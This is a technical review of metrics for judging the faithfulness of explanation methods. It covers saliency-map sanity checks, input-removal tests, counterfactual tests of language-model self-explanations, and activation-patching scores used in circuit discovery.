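Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets, but the ImageNet results do not establish this for deliberate attacks. On Flower, adversarial training raised overlap by 0.08 under random noise and by 0.42 under the top-k attack, so a test that uses only random noise can miss most of the benefit.

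### Similar images or similar outputs?

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the explanation methods for the changed maps, because the gradient correctly describes the model's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore change the definition of similar inputs instead of the measure between explanations. An altered image x′ counts as similar to x only if

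|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where F is the model's logit for the predicted class. Their score is the average L2 distance between the explanations of x and of such images. To produce the images, they train a separate generative network on about 1,500 copies of each original.

On each of three datasets (MNIST, small colour photographs and chest X-rays), the new score ranked the explanation methods in the same order for a well-trained model and a badly trained one. The badly trained models had accuracies between 57% and 77%. An older sensitivity score, which takes the largest L2 distance between an image's explanation and those of nearby training images, was less consistent. On the X-rays, it ranked Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method, third for the well-trained model and last for the badly trained one.

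Kiourti and colleagues want a test that ranks explanation methods in the same order on every model, because it should measure the method rather than the model. However, the L2 distance could also produce a constant order. Their formula does not normalise the explanations, so methods that produce larger values will tend to have larger L2 distances on any model. Repeating the comparison with cosine similarity, or after dividing each map by its L2 norm, would show whether the order reflects stability or scale.

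The condition on outputs is also loose. The experiments illustrate it with δ = 5. If the other logits stay fixed, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 148, so its probability could fall from 0.999 to 0.87 and the outputs would still count as similar. The printed training loss penalises images whose logit falls by less than δ, whereas the definition makes δ an upper limit on the fall. Ju and colleagues objected, in work on text, that an unchanged label is a weak sign of unchanged reasoning. The proposal addresses this objection, but a tighter limit would address it better.

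### Replacing the model's weights

In the tests so far, the image changes and the explanation should stay the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, instead keep the image and replace the model's learned weights with random ones, so the explanation should change. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model has learned. In the main version, they randomise the layer closest to the output first and work back towards the input until the whole network is random. In a second test, they compare explanations from a model trained on correct labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

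"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used four measures of similarity: Spearman correlation with signed values, Spearman correlation with absolute values, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). The gradient and GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, both passed the weight randomisation test. The output of Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed, whether it was used alone or combined with GradCAM. On an X-ray model, the Guided Backprop map with fully random weights was virtually indistinguishable from the original.

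The result for integrated gradients and gradient × input depends on the measure. Signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so both methods clearly pass the test by that measure. Absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and the edge measure all stayed higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several rounds of randomisation.

Spearman correlation can differ greatly depending on whether pixels are ranked by absolute or signed attributions. Suppose 80% of an image is blank, the other pixels are equally bright, and two networks have unrelated gradients. Multiplying the gradients by the input gives every blank pixel an attribution of zero in both maps. With absolute values, these pixels share the lowest rank in each map, and the correlation is 0.98. With signed values, they lie in the middle of both rankings, the other pixels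 fall above or below them at random, and the correlation is 0. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the input dominated the product when they multiplied images by random vectors.

The right version depends on the purpose. The absolute version shows that a viewer who sees only bright and dark pixels could mistake a random model's map for a trained model's, while the signed version shows that the evidence for and against the prediction has changed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and also found that the Spearman correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero once the last layer was randomised.

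### How SSIM compares two maps

SSIM compares small patches at the same position in maps A and B, then averages the results. For each patch, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance between the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, but they also affect how much the nearly uniform parts of a map contribute to the score. For maps with values from −1 to 1, the usual C₂ is 0.0036. Two uncorrelated patches with equal means score 0.02 if both have a standard deviation of 0.3, but 0.95 if both have a standard deviation of 0.01. When maps have a few bright spots on a nearly uniform background, most patches can therefore be scored as nearly identical whatever the model does.

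Under SSIM, GradCAM's maps are among those that change least, close to Guided Backprop's, although Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as passing and Guided Backprop as failing. GradCAM's maps are smooth, so they vary little within a small patch, which may help explain the disagreement. A ranking by SSIM alone would give a much less favourable view of GradCAM.

### Noisy maps pass more easily

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that low similarity after randomisation can come from noise in the explanation. They prove that when the covariance between two maps cannot be negative, expected SSIM is lowest at a covariance of zero. An explanation method that returned random pixels would reach this minimum. As a reference level, Adebayo and colleagues had measured the similarity between gradient maps and random maps, and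 found it was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

Binder and colleagues prove the same result for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps, so switching to either measure does not solve the problem. The mean squared difference is 2 for uncorrelated maps with means near zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments.

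Noise can make an explanation method seem much more sensitive to a model's weights than it is. Suppose that randomising part of a model leaves a correlation of 0.5 between the true explanations before and after. A method without noise would score 0.5, while one whose maps also contain independent noise with three times the variance of the true explanation would score 0.125 and seem four times as sensitive. Comparing maps of the unchanged model for two slightly different images would reveal the noise, because the noisy method would score only 0.25. The results of Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice, since random changes to the image alone left less than 30% of a gradient map's top pixels in place.

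The second objection is that randomisation often changes the model less than one might expect. ResNets contain skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. Even without skip connections, strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay influential. If the strong activations entering a neuron are at least ten times as large as the weak ones, and there are nine weak ones for each strong one, then by their theorem the weak ones have at most about a 9% chance of contributing more after randomisation.

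Rankings from the randomisation test also conflict with those from faithfulness tests. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 photographs and recorded how far the model's output fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. The two tests therefore cannot both be measuring overall quality. This does not prove that Guided Backprop is the better explanation, because blurring also creates unnatural images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

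They advise using the randomisation test only to decide whether an explanation responds to the model's weights at all, and not to rank methods that pass. Guided Backprop's failure under full randomisation is still a serious warning, since neither noise nor a partly intact network explains why its map stays the same. But the gradient's lower similarity score is no longer a reason to prefer it to a smoother method.

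Binder and colleagues also suggest two ways to repair the test: leaving out pixels that the unrandomised layers do not respond to, or subtracting the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both would limit the test to what randomisation can change, but the second has to be adapted to each type of network, and neither stops noise from improving an explanation's score.

Later studies still use the original design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of its tests to models that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scores the same maps by rank correlation and Pearson correlation. Randomising the final classification layer lowered rank correlation more than Pearson correlation. This would be expected if the brightest areas stayed in place while the order of the fainter ones changed. A study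 that reported only rank correlation would therefore make the explanation look more sensitive to the model's weights.

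## Faithfulness tests that change the input

Researchers usually use removal tests to check whether an explanation ranks the right features highest. They rank the features by attribution, remove some of them, run the model again and record how much the output changes. A removed pixel can't be left empty, so they also have to choose a fill, such as the average colour, random noise or a blur. Binder and colleagues, for example, blurred the top-ranked regions of photographs.

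Two common scores look at the top k features from opposite sides. If f is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted,

comprehensiveness = f(full input) − f(input without the top k)

sufficiency = f(full input) − f(top k only).

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on those features, and sufficiency near zero means that they are enough on their own. The two scores can disagree when features are redundant. If "awful" and "terrible" are each enough for a model to classify a film review as negative, removing only "awful" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only "awful" also preserves the prediction, so its sufficiency is 0 too, which is a perfect score.

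Many studies remove features in steps and average the model's output over all the steps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) calls this score Deletion. When the most important pixels are removed first, a low average is good.

### Probabilities and logits

As with Jain and Wallace's TVD limit, a small change in probability can hide a large loss of evidence when the model is almost certain. The table shows two made-up examples of removing part of the input to a two-class model. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class.

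| Prediction | Margin | Change in margin | Probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 → 6 | 4 | 0.99995 → 0.9975 | 0.002 |
| Uncertain | 1 → −1 | 2 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.46 |

Removal changes the logit of the confident prediction twice as much as that of the uncertain one, but changes its probability about 190 times less. Average comprehensiveness based on probabilities therefore depends mostly on the inputs the model was unsure about.

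The choice between margin and probability can also reverse a comparison of two explanation methods on a single input. Suppose that removing method A's top features gives margins of 4, 4 and 4 over three steps, while removing method B's gives 7, 7 and −1. A has the lower average margin (4 against 4.3), but B has the lower average probability (0.76 against 0.98).

Gevaert and colleagues use only the logit of the predicted class, which has a further problem. If every class's logit falls by 4, the probabilities and the margin stay the same, but the score includes the whole drop.

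### One class or all classes

Comprehensiveness follows only the predicted class, whereas TVD and KL cover all of them. In this invented example, a model diagnoses a patient from a written description, and the tester removes one phrase at a time:

| Text | Migraine | Sinusitis | Tension headache | Drop in top class | TVD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | | |
| Without "blocked nose" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
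| Without "bright light" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Removing "blocked nose" has the larger effect under TVD and KL, but removing "bright light" lowers the top class's probability more, and only that removal changes the diagnosis. If the explanation is meant to show why the model predicted migraine, the drop in the top class's probability is the right measure, and an attribution that leaves out "blocked nose" would score unfairly low under TVD. TVD suits an explanation of the model's whole output, including the probabilities of the other diagnoses.

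Gevaert and colleagues also score an explanation by the smallest number of top-ranked pixels whose removal changes the predicted class. They introduced this score because removing pixels can leave the originally predicted class's output almost unchanged while another class overtakes it.

### Removing the head or the tail first

A test that removes the most important features first checks the top of an attribution's ranking, while removing the least important first checks the bottom. In the Deletion test, Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, or about 7,500 in a 224 by 224 image. Two maps that agree on those pixels and their order get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. If the tester keeps removing the least important pixels, however, only the most important ones eventually remain, and the test becomes one of sufficiency, meaning whether those pixels alone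 can support the model's prediction.

Explanation methods can rank very differently under the two orders. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and three noise-averaged variants of each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They first filled removed pixels with the average colour and retrained the classifier on the altered images, a procedure known as ROAR. They then filled each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the rankings of the eight methods.

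| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour-based fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained against not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the best of the four integrated-gradients variants if the least important pixels were removed first, but the worst if the most important were removed first. When the fill was based on neighbouring pixels instead, it was the best in both orders.

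Rong and colleagues trace the conflict to the shape of the removed area. A network that saw only which pixels were missing still reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw full images. A map that outlines the object well leaves a recognisable hole, and a retrained classifier can learn to identify the object from its shape. The resulting high accuracy makes the map look worse when the most important pixels are removed first, but better when the least important are removed first. The hole's shape can't explain the near-zero correlation without retraining, because a classifier that isn't retrained never learns to use it. The unnatural look of the filled images is a more likely cause of that result.

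The proposed ROAD test fills in removed pixels using their neighbours and takes less than 1% of the computing time of retraining. The remaining disagreement is not necessarily an error, since a method can be better at identifying irrelevant pixels than at ranking important ones.

Later work casts doubt on how far ROAD solves the problem. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight explanation methods using six network architectures, four datasets and both removal orders. The methods' rankings often differed between settings, and ROAD was no more consistent than simple baselines when the models and datasets were more varied. Rankings were consistent between stages of the same training run. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing an attribution map usually lowers the model's accuracy after ROAD's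 removals, which counts as a better score. Smoothing a finished map adds no information about the model, so ROAD still partly measures the shape of the removed area.

### Correlations between faithfulness scores

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods on eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They found that most kinds of score correlated only weakly with one another, but that the same score with a different fill usually gave similar results. These are the Spearman correlations between fills on ImageNet:

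| Score | Average against blur | Average against noise | Blur against noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least important first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most important first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, least important first | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Removal of whole regions, most important first | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Removal of whole regions, least important first | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
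| Smallest subset, deletion | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Smallest subset, insertion | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the original pixels back, so most of the image is fill for much of the test. This is probably why noise makes such a difference to insertion.

These correlations need not contradict Rong and colleagues' finding that changing the fill could overturn a ranking. Rong and colleagues compared rankings of explanation methods, while Gevaert and colleagues calculated correlations for one method at a time and then averaged over methods. Their correlations therefore show whether two scores rise and fall together from image to image. The correlations may also be higher because the Deletion score is an average logit with no correction for its starting value. An image with a high starting logit will tend to score high with any fill, whatever the explanation.

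The same distinction matters for removal order. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between scores from the two orders and concluded that testing one is usually enough. That does not follow when ranking explanation methods, because two scores can be strongly correlated across images and still favour different methods.

The choice of score reversed one comparison. On ImageNet, GradCAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the selected scores, but DeepSHAP was far ahead on the scores based on removing whole regions and on finding the smallest subset of the input whose deletion changes the class. The comparison between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT depended more on the dataset than on the score. DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images under most scores, while DeepLIFT did better on most MNIST images under almost all of them.

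### A score that uses sizes as well as order

Ordinary removal tests are blind to the sizes of attributions. Adding the same constant to every pixel's attribution covers the map in haze but leaves the order, and so the score, unchanged. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, therefore propose the magnitude-aligned score (MAS). In its insertion version, they start from a blurred image and restore pixels from the most to the least important. At each step k, they record two numbers between 0 and 1: the model's response M, which is its rescaled probability for the class, and the share D of the total attribution that belongs to the restored pixels. The score is the average over all steps of

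M − |M − D|.

For a photograph of a warplane, the order-only test gave a slightly better score to a noisy map from a variant of integrated gradients than to a sharper one from Guided Backprop. MAS gave the Guided Backprop map the better score.

| Map | Order-only insertion | Penalty | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients variant | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

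Wherever M, the model's response, is larger than D, M − |M − D| equals D, so the model's response cancels out. Here, M was close to 1 almost from the start, so MAS measured little more than how concentrated each map was. Concentration is a weak reason to prefer Guided Backprop, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. MAS does test the model when a map concentrates on the wrong pixels, because D then exceeds M and the score falls.

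A second difficulty is that M is a probability, so it saturates near 0 and 1. Suppose ten regions of an image each raise the margin by 2, taking it from −10 to 10, and an explanation correctly gives them equal attributions. D rises in a straight line, but M stays near 0, jumps in the middle and then stays near 1. The penalty is 0.17, almost as large as for the noisy warplane map, even though the attributions are exactly proportional to the regions' effects on the margin.

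Walker and colleagues also report that MAS ranks methods more consistently across images. For a ResNet on ImageNet, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, rose from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion and from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion. But a score that measured only how concentrated a map is would also be consistent, because some methods always produce sharper maps than others.

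### Changed answers and shifted probabilities

When a language model explains its answer in words, the tester has no list of attributions to work through. Atanasova and colleagues introduced the Counterfactual Test in 2023, which instead adds a word to the input. If the model's answer changes but its new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that the Counterfactual Test ignores large shifts in probability that don't change the top answer. When they asked Llama 2 70B where a business restaurant is likely to be, adding "halal" lowered the probability of "business sector" from 84.6% to 41.9%, but it remained the top answer. In another task, adding "Grey" to a sentence about cars lowered the top answer from 91.3% to 49.6%, and the other option overtook it. The total variation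 distances are nearly identical, at 0.43 and 0.42, but the test counts only the second edit.

They also point out that a model could always pass the test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), is the Pearson correlation between the TVD of each edit and whether the explanation mentions the added word. To score high, the model must mention influential words more often than others. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards. The tasks are e-SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), ECQA (answering multiple-choice common-sense questions) and ComVE (identifying which of two sentences defies common sense).

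| Measure | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Test, unfaithful (lower is better) | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
| CCT with TVD (higher is better) | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| CCT with JSD | 0.412 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| CCT with Spearman instead of Pearson | 0.329 | 0.068 | 0.046 |

ECQA explanations look the most faithful under the Counterfactual Test and the least faithful under CCT. They tend to repeat much of the question, so they mention the added word whether or not it mattered. Replacing TVD with JSD preserves the order of the three tasks. With Spearman's correlation, ECQA ranks ahead of ComVE again, possibly because most edits barely change the probabilities and Spearman gives full weight to the order of these tiny changes.

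CCT differs from the original Counterfactual Test in two ways, and a follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), separates their effects. Its phi-CCT keeps the correlation but records only whether the answer changed. Across 75 models and many prompts, phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original test explained only 9%. Measuring shifts in probability therefore adds little, and the reversal for ECQA comes mainly from checking whether the model also mentions words that *don't* matter.

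### Short explanations and rare effects

Both correlations favour short explanations when few edits change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of edits changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the largest models in the follow-up. Suppose a concise explanation mentions 30% of influential words and 2% of the others, while a detailed one mentions 80% and 30%. The formula that Siegel and colleagues derive for phi-CCT gives these scores:

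| Edits that change the answer | Concise | Detailed | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.22 | 0.13 | Concise |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 | Detailed |

The model behaves identically in both rows, so the tester's choice of edits alone determines which style looks more faithful. In their experiments, Qwen did score higher on both CCT and phi-CCT when they asked it to be concise.

Siegel and colleagues use a score, F-AUROC, that does not depend on how often edits change the answer. They treat the explanation as a classifier that predicts which words mattered. They ask for explanations of five different lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones, and measure the area under the curve. The score runs from 0.5 to 1.

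Under all these measures, faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task, and larger models in a family tended to be more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found the same trend with another test, which asks models to explain an answer by editing the input so that the answer changes. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Whether instruction-tuned models were more faithful than purely pretrained ones depended on the dataset, and explanation length accounted for much of the difference. Siegel and colleagues caution that on common-sense tasks, a plausible explanation and the true one usually coincide, so the trend might not hold where a model has an incentive to conceal the true one.

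The share of edits that change the decision matters for training too. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if it changed the decision. If only 1.4% of factors changed the decision, a model that never mentioned any would earn the reward 98.6% of the time. Its phi-CCT would be undefined, because a correlation requires variation in what the model mentions.

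### Which sentence did the answer come from?

Researchers also use removal tests to explain the answers of retrieval systems, where a language model answers from documents it has looked up. Li and colleagues score each sentence by removing it and adding up the JSD over the tokens of the answer. They checked how often the top-scoring sentence matched the one the dataset marks as the source. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, their method was on average about 10.7% more accurate than existing ones.

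In the experiments of Li and colleagues, JSD outperformed not only KL, TVD and Wasserstein distance but also maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance. Its square is

MMD² = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) K(i, j), summed over all pairs of tokens,

where the kernel K states how similar two tokens are. If K is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise, MMD is the same as L2. Any other kernel requires a choice of token similarity, as Wasserstein distance does. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, both also involve about 23 billion token pairs for each comparison unless the tester uses an approximation, whereas JSD needs one pass through the vocabulary.

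KL is as cheap as JSD, so the case against it rests on how it behaves. Li and colleagues object that it has no upper limit, which lets a few tokens dominate a sentence's score. Suppose removing sentence X lowers the probability of one answer token from 0.9 to one in a million, while removing sentence Y lowers ten tokens from 0.9 to 0.4. If each token has a single rival, the totals are:

| Measure | Sentence X | Sentence Y | More important |
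|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the original | 12.1 | 5.5 | X |
| JSD | 0.53 | 1.48 | Y |

JSD is not always the better choice here. If the one token is the year the user asked for and the ten others belong to surrounding phrases, the user needs sentence X.

The choice of measure matters less when one sentence scores far above the rest. For a question about a Swedish singer's date of birth, the top sentence scored 18.64 and the next 0.24. For a question about where a grocery company is based, the top two scored 6.73 and 6.14, so another measure might well reverse their order.

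The accuracy figures are limited evidence of faithfulness because the marked sentence is the one that supports the correct answer, and a model may have answered from memory instead. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they describe as roughly the median noise. Because the scores are sums over tokens, short answers need a higher average score per token to reach this cutoff than long ones do. A two-token answer needs 0.01 bits per token, while a 40-token answer needs only 0.0005.

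## Faithfulness tests inside the network

Removing words or pixels shows which parts of an input a model depends on. Activation patching tests parts of the network instead. It copies one internal value, an activation, from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with two prompts. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researchers store its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researchers replace one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. The component is usually an attention head or an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component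 carries information about the landmark.

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, but this is a different test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an output that needs two components at once. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run has no effect, while corrupting only one in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behaviour and corrupting one has no effect. Two studies that patch in opposite directions can therefore disagree about a component even when they use the same measure.

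A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test a circuit, they replace the activations outside it and check whether the model still does the task. In the best-known example, the model has to complete sentences such as "After John and Mary sat down, John passed the salt to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

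### Four scores for one change

Four scores are common in these tests:

- **Probability** is the model's probability for the correct answer.
- **Logit difference** is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John".
- **KL** compares the next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary with those of the original model.
- **Accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranks first.

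An invented model with a four-token vocabulary illustrates what each score does not measure. Its logits are 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John", 2 for "the" and 0 for "a".

| Change | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference | KL | "Mary" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Both names lose 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.01 | No |
| "the" and "a" swap logits | 0.64 | 2 | 0.41 | Yes |
| "John" gains 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.13 | Yes |

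Only the last change, to "John", affects how the model chooses between the two names. Logit difference detects only this change, so it misses the first one, after which the model no longer answers with a name at all. KL is three times as large for the swap of "the" and "a" as for the change to "John", although the swap has nothing to do with the task. The change to "John" does not affect accuracy, because "Mary" still ranks first.

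### Parts that push against the answer

The IOI circuit includes two attention heads, numbered 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the correct name. Such heads can be hard to detect when the measure is probability, because probability can't fall below zero. Lowering the logit of "Mary" by 2 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.12, but a probability of 0.03 only to 0.004.

Zhang and Nanda encountered this limit when they corrupted the prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". The original answer then had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the cutoff at −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected, although it was detected with both logit difference and KL divergence.

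Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both. KL isn't a reliable substitute. When only the first two names were replaced, KL also failed to detect either head, but logit difference again detected both.

The choice of score matters less for the strongest components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, logit difference with token replacement detected four attention heads at the last position of the prompt. KL divergence detected three of them, and probability detected two. All three scores detected the two heads that earlier work had found to move the answer to that position.

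### The last token of the subject

Meng and colleagues hypothesised that language models recall facts in their middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject (for example, the end of "The Eiffel Tower"). To test this, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

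| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last token has a larger total effect than the middle tokens. Under replacement, the last token leads on both scores, and only the size of its lead changes. Under noise, the ratio crosses 1, so the last token matters more by probability but the middle tokens matter more by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda conclude only that probability gives more weight to the last token. Because this reversal compares totals, the last token could still matter more than any single middle token when a subject has several.

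One possible cause is that probability gives more weight to effects concentrated in a few places. Suppose the choice is between two answers and the corrupted model's logit difference is −5. Patching one layer at the last token adds 4, while patching each of four layers at a middle token on its own adds 1. The effects at each token total 4 in logit difference. In probability, the last token's effect is 0.262, almost six times the middle token's total of 0.045.

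Dividing by a small probability can exaggerate effects further. Zhang and Nanda examined a score, used in a study of arithmetic, that includes the change in probability divided by the corrupted model's probability. In that ratio, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts ten times as much as a rise from 0.10 to 0.20. With token replacement, the score produced an extremely sharp peak in the map of important layers, largely because the denominator was tiny.

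The method of corruption also affects the result. In the factual test, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did, whichever score Zhang and Nanda used. They prefer replacement because noise creates inputs unlike any in training. On IOI prompts, three important heads normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name, but under noise they give the two names 26% and 21%.

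### Searching for circuits

Automatic searches repeat such tests thousands of times, so the choice of score affects which circuit they find. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal raises KL by less than a threshold. The paper compared ACDC with head importance scoring (HISP), which estimates importance from gradients, and subnetwork probing (SP), which learns which components to keep.

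The researchers ran all three methods with KL and with a score specific to each task. That score was logit difference for IOI and Python documentation. For the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence with a later year, it was the difference between the total probabilities of valid and invalid years. The table shows how well the methods recovered the connections in circuits people found by hand, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

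| Task | KL: ACDC, HISP, SP | Task score: ACDC, HISP, SP |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982, 0.805, 0.937 | 0.972, 0.821, 0.942 |
| Greater-than | 0.853, 0.693, 0.806 | 0.461, 0.706, 0.812 |
| IOI | 0.869, 0.789, 0.823 | 0.589, 0.836, 0.707 |

When the score changes, ACDC drops from first to last on two of the three tasks. On the third, Python documentation, the order stays the same.

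ACDC does badly with logit difference partly because deleting a head that pushes against the answer raises the score, sometimes above the original model's, so the score gives no reason to keep that head. The full model's logit difference on IOI is 4.11, but some of the circuits that the searches found exceeded 15. KL penalises a departure from the model in either direction. Even so, ACDC with KL found the two heads that push against the answer only at a very low threshold, where it also kept many heads that were not in the published circuit.

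Conmy and colleagues also tried matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but the search became unstable. They consider KL the least flawed score they tested. Their evidence is limited because the hand-found circuits may contain mistakes and because the replacement values matter about as much as the score. With KL held fixed, replacing activations with zeros instead of corrupted values lowered ACDC's result on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539.

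KL and logit difference agree better when the circuits are already given. They rank five versions of the Python documentation circuit in the same order. However, the best version has a logit difference of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so logit difference alone would make the circuit look better than the model it is meant to explain. Its KL of 0.33 shows that its outputs still differ from the model's.

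KL is at its minimum, zero, when the model is unchanged, so its slope there is also zero. A method that estimates each connection's effect from that slope will therefore give every connection a score of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids this by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients does for input features.

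### Which score to use

Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several scores, which takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference most when the scores conflict. They prefer logit difference mainly because components add their outputs together inside the network, so each contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logits, while its effect on a probability depends on how high that probability already was.

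Logit difference can still give false positives. Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch simply damages the model so that it has little preference for any token. If the logit difference rises to −1, the usual formula

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

gives a recovery of 38%, although the patch has restored no knowledge of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers' logits separately. They consider accuracy unsuitable for exploring a network, because it ignores every contribution that doesn't cross a threshold, but acceptable for confirming a finished circuit.

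Their preference for logit difference is compatible with the case for KL in automatic searches. A researcher who patches one head at a time wants to isolate the choice between two names, whereas an algorithm that deletes thousands of connections needs a score that doesn't improve when the circuit's behavior departs from the model's.

Two studies from 2026 found little difference between scores. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied how adding a vector to a model's activations makes it refuse or comply with requests. For Gemma 2 2B, circuits that they found with logit difference were almost exactly as faithful as circuits that they found with a "directional" KL:

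KL(unsteered‖patched) − KL(steered‖patched).

This agreement says little about ordinary KL. If p is the steered model's distribution, p* the unsteered model's and z the patched model's logits, the directional version simplifies to

Σ (pⱼ − p*ⱼ) zⱼ + a constant.

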